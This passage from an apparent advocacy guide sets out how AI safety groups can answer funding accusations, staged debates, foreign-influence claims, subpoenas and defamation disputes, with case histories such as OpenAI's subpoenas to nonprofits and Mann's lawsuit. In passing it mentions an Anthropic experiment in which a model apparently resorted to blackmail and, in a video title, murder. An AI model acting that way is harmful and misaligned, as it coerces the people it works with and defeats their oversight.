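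The reply should appear where the audience saw the claim, whether under a post, in a newspaper or in the written record of a committee hearing. The laboratory should also put a full version on a permanent page with the data, so every shorter reply can link to it.

### When to refuse a staged debate

Schmid and Betsch's results support attending a debate that will take place anyway, because audiences were worse off when nobody answered the denier. But since the discussion usually did some harm even with an advocate present, they thought it better to refuse if that would lead the organisers to cancel.

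Whether to attend therefore depends on how likely the event is to be cancelled if the organisation refuses. If an unanswered opponent would do 100 units of damage and a good reply would halve that, attending results in 50 units. Refusing results in 100 if the event goes ahead and none if it is cancelled, so refusing is better only if the chance of cancellation is above 50%. A podcast host with another guest ready will probably go ahead, while a university that has promised its audience two sides may cancel.

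Schmid and Betsch also accept refusing a debate when the format is not serious or the speaker's safety is at risk. An AI safety group should consider the subject as well. It is legitimate to debate whether AI could escape human control, and a group that always declined to do so would look evasive. But a debate cannot settle whether the laboratory faked its transcripts, which is a question of fact. The laboratory should decline that debate and send the organisers the transcripts, along with a written answer to read out if the event goes ahead.

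## Answering attacks on funding, motives and associates

An opponent who cannot fault a study can still attack the people behind it by asking who pays them, what they stand to gain and who they associate with. The attacker doesn't need to understand the research, and the accusation can do as much damage as pointing out a real flaw.

### How much an accusation costs

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) asked 439 US students and 199 other US adults to rate scientific claims on a six-point scale. The claims were unfamiliar or invented, for example that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some came with a sentence attacking the study or the scientist. The table shows how many points each kind of attack took off the average rating.

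| Attack | Example | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the study | It had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fraud in this study | The scientist fabricated some of its data | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fraud in an earlier study | The scientist fabricated data in another paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker has paid the scientist for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
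| Poor education | The scientist's university has very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sloppiness | Colleagues think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences between the first four attacks were too small to distinguish from chance, and the last two had no reliable effect. An opponent therefore gains much more by mentioning a payment than by calling a researcher incompetent.

Participants read each accusation stated as fact, without a reply, about a subject on which they had no opinion. Scientists may also react differently. Barnes and colleagues mention earlier work in which scientists judged a researcher's credibility much more by method than by funding. If so, an accusation about funding is more dangerous to an advocacy group, which has to persuade legislators and voters, than to a research group whose readers can assess its methods.

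### What repairs the damage

Other psychologists and political scientists have tested replies to accusations, though on behalf of defendants, job applicants and politicians rather than safety groups.

Disclosure works better when it comes before an attack. In mock trials that Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle ran in 1993, damaging information did less harm if the side it hurt revealed it before the opponent did. Disclosure can still put people off. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 US doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named an industry funder as when it named a public one.

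Denial is riskier than apology because later evidence can contradict it. In a 2004 study, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job interview in which an accountant faced an accusation over a past tax return. When the accusation was of dishonesty, denying it restored more trust than apologising, but if evidence of guilt appeared later, an apology would have been better. An allegation about money is usually an allegation of dishonesty, so a group should deny it firmly, but only as far as its documents support the denial.

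A denial may leave some suspicion even when people believe it. Emily Thorson found in 2016 that people who read a false accusation about a fictional politician's campaign donor thought less of the politician, although they had accepted a correction.

Rebutting an attack seems to hurt the attacker more than it helps the target. In Gina Garramone's 1985 experiment on political advertising, a candidate's rebuttal turned viewers against the opponent without improving their view of the candidate. Outside endorsement is more promising if it comes from someone unexpected. Adam Berinsky found that a Republican was especially effective at correcting a rumour about President Obama's health reform, which Republicans opposed. An AI safety laboratory might similarly ask a researcher who doubts its forecasts to confirm that its test results are genuine.

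### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

When David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter criticising AI alarmism. She had mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. According to Roytburg, she traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors included Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She put their combined spending at over $1 billion, with Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest giver. Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, similarly accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to impose rules on the whole country.

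Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern. It defended the grants without denying that they dominate the field. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics believed, and that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people take it seriously.

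Some versions of the charge exaggerate the sums involved. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a June 2026 report from a conservative group, describes a network of donors around Moskovitz and accuses it of operating through front groups, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). According to the New York Post's summary, the network had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, so about 86% of the total was unspent. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's presentation deceptive. The report also credits Coefficient Giving with $3.9 billion in grants, but the foundation gives heavily to global health as well as AI. It publishes a list of its grants, and receiving one of them does not make an organisation a front group.

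### What concentrated funding implies

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors fund much of the work on AI safety, and this is a reasonable concern. Thirty groups with the same main donor do not count as thirty independent sources, and their staff may avoid subjects or conclusions that the donor would dislike.

Bias from a funder doesn't make an organisation's arguments false. Suppose a reader gives a surprising test result an even chance of being true. An unbiased laboratory might report the result 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so its report should raise the reader's estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the funder's wishes make the laboratory report the result 45% of the time when it is false, the estimate should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45), or about 67%, which is still above the original 50%. These percentages are invented, but they show that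 a biased source can deserve less trust without its report being evidence against its own claim.

If a laboratory publishes its transcripts and an outsider confirms the result, it hardly matters who funded the work. Nobody can check a forecast about losing control of AI in that way, so criticism of funding has more force against forecasts than against test results.

The claim that donors manufactured public concern is much weaker. Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides the spending of American philanthropists. If donors had created the public's fears, the public would probably also share the donors' priorities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group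 of marketers working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI. They worried more about job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic belongs to the movement under attack, but it had no obvious reason to invent a finding that shows how little its cause had persuaded people.

### Money behind influencers, journalists and grassroots groups

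Some safety groups do now pay to change public opinion. FLI has funded 30 projects to produce content on AI safety, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million from a single paid collaboration. A fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society.

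The fellowship's rule specified a subject but did not require a particular conclusion, and some of the creators remain unconvinced. Hank Green, whose programme SciShow carried a ControlAI sponsorship, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Safety groups should still make sure viewers can see who paid, the same standard they apply to Build American AI. They should also check the facts in videos they sponsor, including the titles. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". He had found a basis for the word in the company's paper, but a critic could fairly call the change sensationalism.

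Opponents have also criticised the Tarbell Center, which receives money from FLI and pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI at established newsrooms. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that OpenAI had complained about an NBC article involving a Tarbell fellow. The centre replied that it keeps "a strict firewall" between funding and editorial output. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC had disclosed FLI's role. A firewall can protect individual articles, but donors still influence how many reporters cover AI, so the centre should concede that part of the criticism.

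In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (September 2026), Crozier extended the criticism to groups backed by "allies" of Anthropic. A group facing this charge should ask which payment the critic means, because an ally may be a donor, an investor or someone who merely agrees with Anthropic.

Humans First, a group that appeals to Trump's supporters, faces a similar suspicion from the right. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful AI models examined before release. But effective altruists were involved in the group's origins, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies wonder whether it is "astroturf", a funded campaign posing as a popular one. If Humans First concealed a major donor, that suspicion would be correct, even if every signatory was sincere.

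### Rules that favour incumbents

Industry-backed super PACs accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, which received early investment from Moskovitz and Tallinn. A donor who owns part of an AI company does have a financial interest in rules that burden its rivals.

Anthropic has answered that effective governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. When it announced a donation to Public First Action, it called for independent testing, civil penalties and government power to block dangerous models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI laboratories. He added that many were at risk of being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. His criticism is nearly the opposite of the opponents' complaint, but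 it concerns the same conflict of interest.

Whether a rule protects incumbents depends largely on who has to obey it. If compliance costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.02% of it and a start-up with $20 million loses 10%. A law can avoid this by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Such a threshold protects start-ups but does not fully answer the charge of favouring incumbents, since a company that already does the required testing gains on large rivals that don't. A safety group should therefore reply with the text of the bill and an estimate of who would pay, rather than defend its motives.

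### Foreign influence

On 21 July 2026, six Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. In their letter (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, 2026), they asked whether groups campaigning on export controls and AI infrastructure, such as data centres, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which covers people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests. They named the Party for Socialism and Liberation and a network of left-wing nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. They did not name any AI safety group.

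Much of their evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, used to advise Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory. Lyman documents real links, including Singham's funding of nonprofits that oppose US export controls, and notes that Chinese state media criticise American data centres while China subsidises its own. But the headline figure of more than $2 billion in foreign money covers many kinds of US advocacy. The figure for twelve groups opposing data centres is just over $39 million, mainly from Swiss, British and Danish donors. Lyman also treats the 107 days between a coalition's letter demanding a moratorium on data centres and a Senate bill proposing one as a sign of coordination, but legislators often take up a proposal within months because they agree with it.

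The members also cited OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and posted about data centres raising electricity bills. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that they shifted public opinion. This finding is credible because OpenAI depends on data centres and could have benefited from describing opponents of data centres as Chinese dupes.

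Foreign governments can amplify a view that people already hold. In a survey cited in ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026), 71% of respondents opposed data centre construction. The risk-management company Alethea described foreign states as amplifying a "homegrown" revolt. Lyman himself accepts that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the grid.

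AI safety groups have more reason to worry about other accusations. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. He alleged it was trying to shape US policy without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). In September 2026 President Trump called people who say AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The same month, the Justice Department warned that people who publicly further a foreign power's goals might have to register. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, read the warning as aimed at AI's critics, although it named no particular protests.

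A group that hasn't been named in an attack doesn't need to defend organisations it doesn't work with. It should list its own foreign grants openly, including those from Tallinn, who is Estonian, and have a lawyer check whether FARA applies. It should be equally open about contact with Chinese researchers. Lyman criticises a Senate panel on AI's existential threat because two of its four speakers had Chinese government posts, but he accepts that the US and China may one day have to negotiate on AI safety.

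### Blame for the attacks on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Gunfire followed within three days, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI, and prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, with attempted murder. At his court appearance in July, the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

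Weiss-Blatt read some of Moreno-Gama's online posts and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had radicalised him. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said such ideas "do have consequences" (NonZero Newsletter). He also admitted that AI companies needed to do "a much better job" of talking about AI (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies need to do a much better*).

FLI condemned the attack the same day. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both protest groups also condemned it and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also described his connection to the group. He had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous", a detail that OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI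 CEO's home* (2026) also reported.

This was a good reply because it gave a specific account of the link, including the awkward message, before critics could present it as a secret. Saying only that he was not a member would have been true but would have looked evasive once someone found the posts.

The broader accusation is harder to answer. Moreno-Gama had evidently read warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, so safety groups cannot simply say that their arguments played no part. But Altman himself gave a similar warning in 2015, when he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out. If such a warning is sincere and supported by reasons, a crime by someone who read it does not make it wrong.

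Groups can still reduce the danger. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argued that less apocalyptic rhetoric would help to prevent violence. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, which encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blaming the safety community was inappropriate, and that it was time to think about how to stop debates about AI safety from leading people to extremist ideas. Groups can state the risk as strongly as the evidence justifies, while always adding that violence is wrong and giving frightened readers something lawful to do. They should moderate their forums and report threats to the police.

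### A disclosure procedure

A group should publish a page declaring its interests before anyone attacks it. The page should list each significant donor, the amount, the date and the share of the group's income, and say if a donor owns part of an AI company. Senior staff should declare their shareholdings, consulting work and recent employers. US law generally lets nonprofits keep donors' names private, and some donors have good reason to fear harassment. If the group accepts anonymous money, it should say how much and ask an outside auditor to confirm that none of it comes from an AI company or a foreign government.

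A safety organisation needs written limits on its funders' influence, and should publish them. The grant agreement should bar the donor from choosing results, editing a report or delaying its release. Staff who own shares in a company should not evaluate its models. Some groups could cap any one donor's share of their income at, say, a third. Most AI safety groups would struggle to meet such a cap because there are so few donors. But they can build a reserve of six months' costs, which would let them refuse an improper request.

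When the charge comes, the group should answer it once, starting with whatever is true. Suppose an opponent says that an investor in a rival AI company has "bought" a laboratory's latest study. The laboratory could reply:

> It's true that 62% of our income this year came from a foundation whose founder owns shares in an AI company. We have listed the grant on our website since it began. The grant agreement, linked here, gives the foundation no say over what we publish, and the foundation did not see this study before release. All 450 transcripts are public, and a researcher with no connection to us or the foundation has checked our count.

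This reply doesn't mention who funds the opponent, since that would change the subject and probably do nothing for the laboratory's reputation. If the accusation reveals a grant that the laboratory forgot to list, the laboratory should correct the page as openly as it would correct a wrong figure.

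## Responding to subpoenas, records requests and lawsuits

An opponent with lawyers can demand an organisation's private emails or sue it, and either can use up months of staff time even if the organisation has done nothing wrong. Some legal demands are legitimate, because courts need evidence from outsiders to settle disputes and legislatures need information to write laws. The best-documented cases come from the United States, where the rules vary by court and by kind of demand, so past cases cannot replace a lawyer's advice.

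### Choices on receiving a demand

However it responds, the organisation should first stop staff from deleting anything relevant and turn off automatic message deletion. Destroying documents after a demand arrives can be a crime, and even the suspicion of it damaged the scientists in the East Anglia emails affair. The organisation then has five choices, which it can combine.

| Choice | Cost | Main risk |
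|---|---|---|
| Comply in full | Staff and lawyers must search and review everything | Sources, donors and candid emails reach the opponent for good |
| Negotiate a narrower demand | Some lawyers' time, usually far less than full compliance | The sender may accept the first batch and then ask for more |
| Object in writing | Usually a few days of a lawyer's time | The sender may ask a judge to order compliance |
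| Ask a court to cancel ("quash") the demand | Thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands | The court may order the organisation to produce the documents |
| Publicise it | Little money | The demand may displace the organisation's cause in the news, and the duty to respond remains |

A written objection is often the best-value response to a subpoena for documents. In US federal lawsuits, an organisation that is not a party to the case has 14 days after receiving the subpoena to object, or less if the documents are due sooner. It can then withhold the disputed documents unless a judge orders their release, so the sender has to decide whether they are worth a court hearing. If the organisation asks the court to quash the subpoena instead, it has to start the hearing and pay for it.

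Negotiating a narrower request can save most of the cost of complying. Suppose a small nonprofit has 60,000 messages that mention an AI company, and its lawyer charges $300 an hour and can review 50 messages an hour. Reviewing them all would cost $360,000. If the company agrees to accept only messages about one alleged donor, and a search finds 300, the review would cost $1,800.

Grounds for objecting to a subpoena include irrelevance, excessive burden and the confidentiality of legal advice. Advocacy groups can also rely on freedom of association. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, withhold its members' names from the state of Alabama because exposing them could deter people from joining. Courts weigh this protection against the sender's need for the information.

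Some officials can demand documents without filing a lawsuit. A state attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas too, and courts rarely block one in advance because the Constitution shields legislators from suits over their official work. A recipient who thinks a congressional subpoena is unlawful can usually challenge it only by refusing to comply and risking a contempt vote, which can lead to prosecution.

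### Virginia's attorney general and the University of Virginia

In April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's attorney general, demanded the University of Virginia's records on Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had worked there from 1999 to 2005. Mann was the "Mike" in the phrase "Mike's Nature trick" from the East Anglia emails. Cuccinelli, a well-known opponent of mainstream climate science, made the demand under the Fraud Against Taxpayers Act, a state law against cheating the government. He wanted documents about five research grants and Mann's emails with colleagues going back to 1999.

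The university at first said it was inclined to comply. The ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group, says that it and the American Association of University Professors then wrote to urge the university to fight the demands. On 27 May the university asked a county court to set them aside. It had to hire an outside law firm because its own lawyers answered to the attorney general.

The judge ruled for the university that August, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Cuccinelli v. Rector & Visitors of University of Virginia*. Four of the five grants were federal, so Cuccinelli could not investigate them under the state law, and he had not given enough reason to suspect fraud. But the judge said Cuccinelli could ask about the one state grant, and he issued a revised demand within a month.

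The Virginia Supreme Court ended the dispute in March 2012 on narrower grounds. The fraud law allowed such demands only against a "person", and the court held that the university, as a state agency, was not one. The University of Virginia (2012) reported legal costs of $570,698, which it paid from private funds. Cuccinelli's office said it would drop the revised demand.

The final ruling is little help to a private AI safety group, because such a law would probably treat the group as a person. The court did not decide the ACLU's broader argument that academic freedom protected the emails. The county judge's reasoning is more useful in other cases, since a group can ask any investigator to say what wrongdoing they suspect and how the documents relate to it.

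The American Tradition Institute, a conservative group, requested climate scientist Michael Mann's emails from the University of Virginia under the state's freedom of information law. In 2014 the state Supreme Court let the university withhold unpublished research correspondence as "proprietary". Such laws apply to public bodies and generally not to private nonprofits. But an AI safety group's emails may still become public if it sends them to a legislator or to a researcher at a state university, so its staff should write them expecting that others could read them.

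### Lamar Smith's demands to NOAA

In June 2015 scientists led by Thomas Karl at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a paper in *Science*. They had corrected problems in the global temperature record and found no sign of the slowdown in warming since 1998 that earlier studies had reported. Representative Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, accused NOAA of altering the data "to get politically correct results" in time for President Obama's new rules on power plants.

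NOAA gave the committee its data and several briefings but withheld the scientists' emails. *Chairman Smith Backs Off on Demands for NOAA Scientists' Emails* (Halpern, 2015) reports that Smith issued a subpoena on 13 October for seven years of correspondence, notes and peer review comments. NOAA still refused, saying that confidentiality was "essential to frank discourse among scientists", according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Stiff-Arms House Science Committee Subpoena Questioning 'Hiatus' Study*. Smith then threatened the agency's head, Kathryn Sullivan, with legal enforcement.

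In a partial compromise in December, Smith let NOAA begin with officials who were not scientists, and NOAA sent some of their messages two weeks later. Scientific American's *U.S. Lawmakers Expand Probe of Climate Study* reported that NOAA eventually handed over more than 300 pages. But in February 2016 Smith complained about the slow pace and widened the search. The American Meteorological Society protested that he now wanted documents from every scientist in NOAA's satellite and data service, and that this increased the "chilling effect" on research.

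A real scientific dispute lay behind the demand. Henry (2016), in *House Committee Chairman and NOAA Administrator Spar on Climate Change Study*, printed a transcript of a March hearing at which Smith repeatedly asked Sullivan to choose between Karl's paper and a newer one that disagreed with it. She replied that she welcomed the debate in the scientific literature. Even Mann had co-written a paper that found a temporary slowdown. But a disagreement about how to correct old measurements did not show that anyone had falsified them.

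Other scientists settled much of the question without reading any emails. Ships had once supplied most ocean temperature readings, and those taken at their engine-room intakes tended to be slightly too warm. As buoys replaced ships, the combined record showed less warming than had occurred. Karl's team had corrected for this change. In January 2017 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues published a test of the correction in *Science Advances*, using separate records from buoys, satellites and floating robotic sensors so that no record mixed instruments. All of them agreed closely with NOAA's new ocean record, which showed warming of about 0.12°C per decade over roughly the last two decades, compared with about 0.07°C in NOAA's previous version.

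Smith said a whistleblower had told him NOAA rushed the paper out despite staff objections. A month after the replication, John Bates, a retired NOAA scientist, made a similar complaint in public and accused Karl of failing to archive the data properly. Bates told a reporter he was not alleging data tampering. His complaint was about NOAA's procedures, which the replication had not tested. An agency can investigate such a complaint without giving its scientists' emails to a politician.

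### The Union of Concerned Scientists refuses

In July 2016 Smith subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts, who were investigating whether ExxonMobil had misled investors and the public about climate change. He also subpoenaed eight nonprofits, including the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group whose published research had informed the investigations. He ordered UCS to hand over all its communications with state attorneys general and other nonprofits about climate change, according to UCS's *Science Group Rejects Lamar Smith Subpoena* (2016).

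Smith's reasons changed over the summer, as Thomas (2016) describes in *Chairman Smith Asserts Subpoena Authority by Linking State Investigations to Federal R&D*. He first alleged a coordinated attempt to deprive companies and scientists of free speech. After the recipients replied that corporate fraud was outside his committee's remit, he argued that the investigations might discourage companies from paying for research, which Congress might then have to fund. This worry was reasonable in itself, because a company may do less research if officials can use the results against it. The meteorologists similarly feared that government scientists would write less freely if politicians could read their emails.

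Whether the worry justified the subpoenas was less clear. Most of the law professors at a committee hearing in September defended Smith's powers. Charles Tiefer, a former lawyer for the House, replied that no House committee had enforced a subpoena against a state attorney general in 200 years. A Democratic member pointed out that the science committee had issued only one subpoena in its history before 2015. Smith said it had issued 25 since then and was still counting.

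UCS refused to release its internal correspondence but offered to brief the committee on its work. When Smith accused it of withholding information it had shared elsewhere, UCS sent him more than 1,300 printed pages of its public material. *Sharing Our Climate Deception Research with Lamar Smith (Again)* (Halpern, 2016) includes a photograph of Halpern holding the stack. Halpern worked for UCS and was making a point for its supporters, but the delivery also made it harder for Smith to say that UCS was hiding its research.

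Smith reissued the subpoenas to the two attorneys general in February 2017 and made them even broader, according to a letter in which the Maryland Attorney General (2017) and colleagues in other states asked him to withdraw them. New York refused again. The committee never went to court to enforce its demands, and Smith left Congress in January 2019. UCS kept its emails, but no judge ruled that it had a right to withhold them. If the House had voted to hold UCS in contempt, the group would have faced a long and expensive case.

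### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. In 2025, during that lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the change. They included Tyler Johnston's Midas Project and Encode, the AI policy group whose lawyer Nathan Calvin later heard from the fictitious reporter "Michael Chen". OpenAI also subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

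Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post very critical of the company, reprints all nine requests in OpenAI's subpoena to Encode. Six concerned Musk, his associates or his attempt to buy OpenAI, though two of these also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. In the other three, OpenAI sought the name of every Encode funder with the amount and date of each gift, everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and everything it had about SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, which the legislature was still debating when the subpoena arrived.

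Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating with its critics. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case that supported some of his arguments, and Kwon thought this raised "legitimate questions". He called the subpoena routine and said lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents at first and then negotiate. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, one of the company's lawyers, said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, according to The Decoder.

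OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. He was suing the company and had offered $97.4 billion for it, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Evidence that he was secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI could have been relevant to its counterclaims against him. That doesn't explain why OpenAI requested everything about SB 53, which would have covered Encode's discussions with legislators even if Musk had nothing to do with them. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had campaigned with some of the recipients, noted that Encode's brief already disclosed its funding and that three of the other groups had filed no brief in the case.

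The recipients' responses varied. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. The lawyers told OpenAI that some of the documents did not exist and objected to producing others, including Calvin's private messages. Calvin says the company never replied to the objection. He waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before telling the full story, to avoid distracting from the bill. He described a sheriff's deputy arriving at his home during dinner. Kwon answered that the deputy was working for a firm that delivers legal papers and had called ahead.

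Johnston, then the Midas Project's only employee, spoke to a lawyer and to other subpoena recipients and learned that he did not have to produce everything requested. He said he would readily have answered a question about Musk's money. But the full request would have exposed confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organisation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. She worried that the subpoenas were distracting attention from what would happen to the OpenAI nonprofit's assets.

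The court had already become sceptical of OpenAI's wider search for evidence. In August a magistrate judge said the court was reconsidering what it had allowed, given the "scope of the discovery" OpenAI was pursuing. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge also blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer and any involvement by Meta, at least for now. This supported the nonprofits' complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but it was not a ruling on the subpoenas they had received.

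Some OpenAI staff also objected. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking out might risk his career. He argued that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His criticism is more persuasive than the subpoenaed groups' because he had nothing to gain from it and agreed with OpenAI that Musk was "out to get us".

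The costs were considerable for such small groups. Calvin estimated that free legal help had saved his three-person organisation thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston's group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute, as Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. AI safety groups should therefore buy such insurance before a dispute begins.

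Kwon said in October 2025 that the period for gathering evidence had closed, and complained that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. OpenAI completed its restructuring that month, and in 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit. The nonprofits had withheld most of what OpenAI wanted. Publicity had led Kwon to publish the subpoenas' wording, which let outsiders see how broad they were.

It is still uncertain whether OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee, who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way, but thought OpenAI might simply have failed to supervise aggressive lawyers. An organisation in Encode's position can describe the requests and their effects without claiming to know the motive.

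### What anti-SLAPP laws cover

Anti-SLAPP laws would not normally have helped these nonprofits, because OpenAI had not sued them. These laws let a defendant ask for early dismissal of a suit over public speech, and the plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. In many states, the court also pauses the exchange of documents while it decides. A defendant who wins can usually recover legal fees, which makes a weak suit expensive to bring.

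Anti-SLAPP laws leave large gaps. There is no federal one, some states have none, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws. The state laws generally do not cover subpoenas from someone else's lawsuit, investigations by attorneys general or demands from Congress. They also do not stop a plaintiff with good evidence, nor should they. If an AI safety group falsely accused a named executive of bribery, the executive would be entitled to sue.

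The same laws protect an organisation's opponents. If a company sues an advocacy group over an advertisement, as the cigarette maker Lorillard did over anti-smoking advertisements, the company can use one of these laws against the group only if the group countersues over the company's own statements. More commonly, a safety organisation or one of its researchers sues a critic for defamation and the critic invokes the law, as happened to Mann.

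### Michael Mann's defamation suit

In 2012 Rand Simberg compared Mann to Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach convicted of sexually abusing children, and wrote that Mann had "molested and tortured data". Mann was by then at Penn State too. Simberg's post appeared on a blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank. Mark Steyn repeated the comparison on the website of *National Review*, a conservative magazine, and called Mann's research "fraudulent". Mann sued both writers and both publishers that year.

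In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that a damaging statement was false and that the writer acted with "actual malice", meaning that the writer knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. This standard protects people who make honest mistakes in public arguments, and it makes defamation cases slow and hard to win.

The publishers and Simberg asked for dismissal under the District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law, which is meant to end weak suits quickly. A judge refused in January 2014, and appeals over that decision added almost six years to the case, ending when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it in November 2019. Justice Samuel Alito, who wanted to take the case, objected that a trial following a possibly mistaken ruling was "no small burden" for someone claiming free speech.

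The court released both publishers in 2021. By Mann's account, *National Review* escaped liability for Steyn's article because Steyn was not its employee. In early 2024, more than eleven years after Mann sued, a jury found that both writers had defamed him. It awarded him $1 in compensation from each, an amount that recognises a wrong without finding a substantial financial loss. It added punitive damages of $1 million against Steyn and $1,000 against Simberg, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026).

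In March 2025 Judge Alfred Irving cut Mann's $1 million award to $5,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he had already ordered Mann to pay *National Review* about $530,000 under the anti-SLAPP law. In May he ordered Mann to pay $477,350.80 towards CEI's and Simberg's costs. In *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation*, Mann (2025) announced that he had dropped his appeal against *National Review* in exchange for the magazine giving up its claim, which was by then about $541,000.

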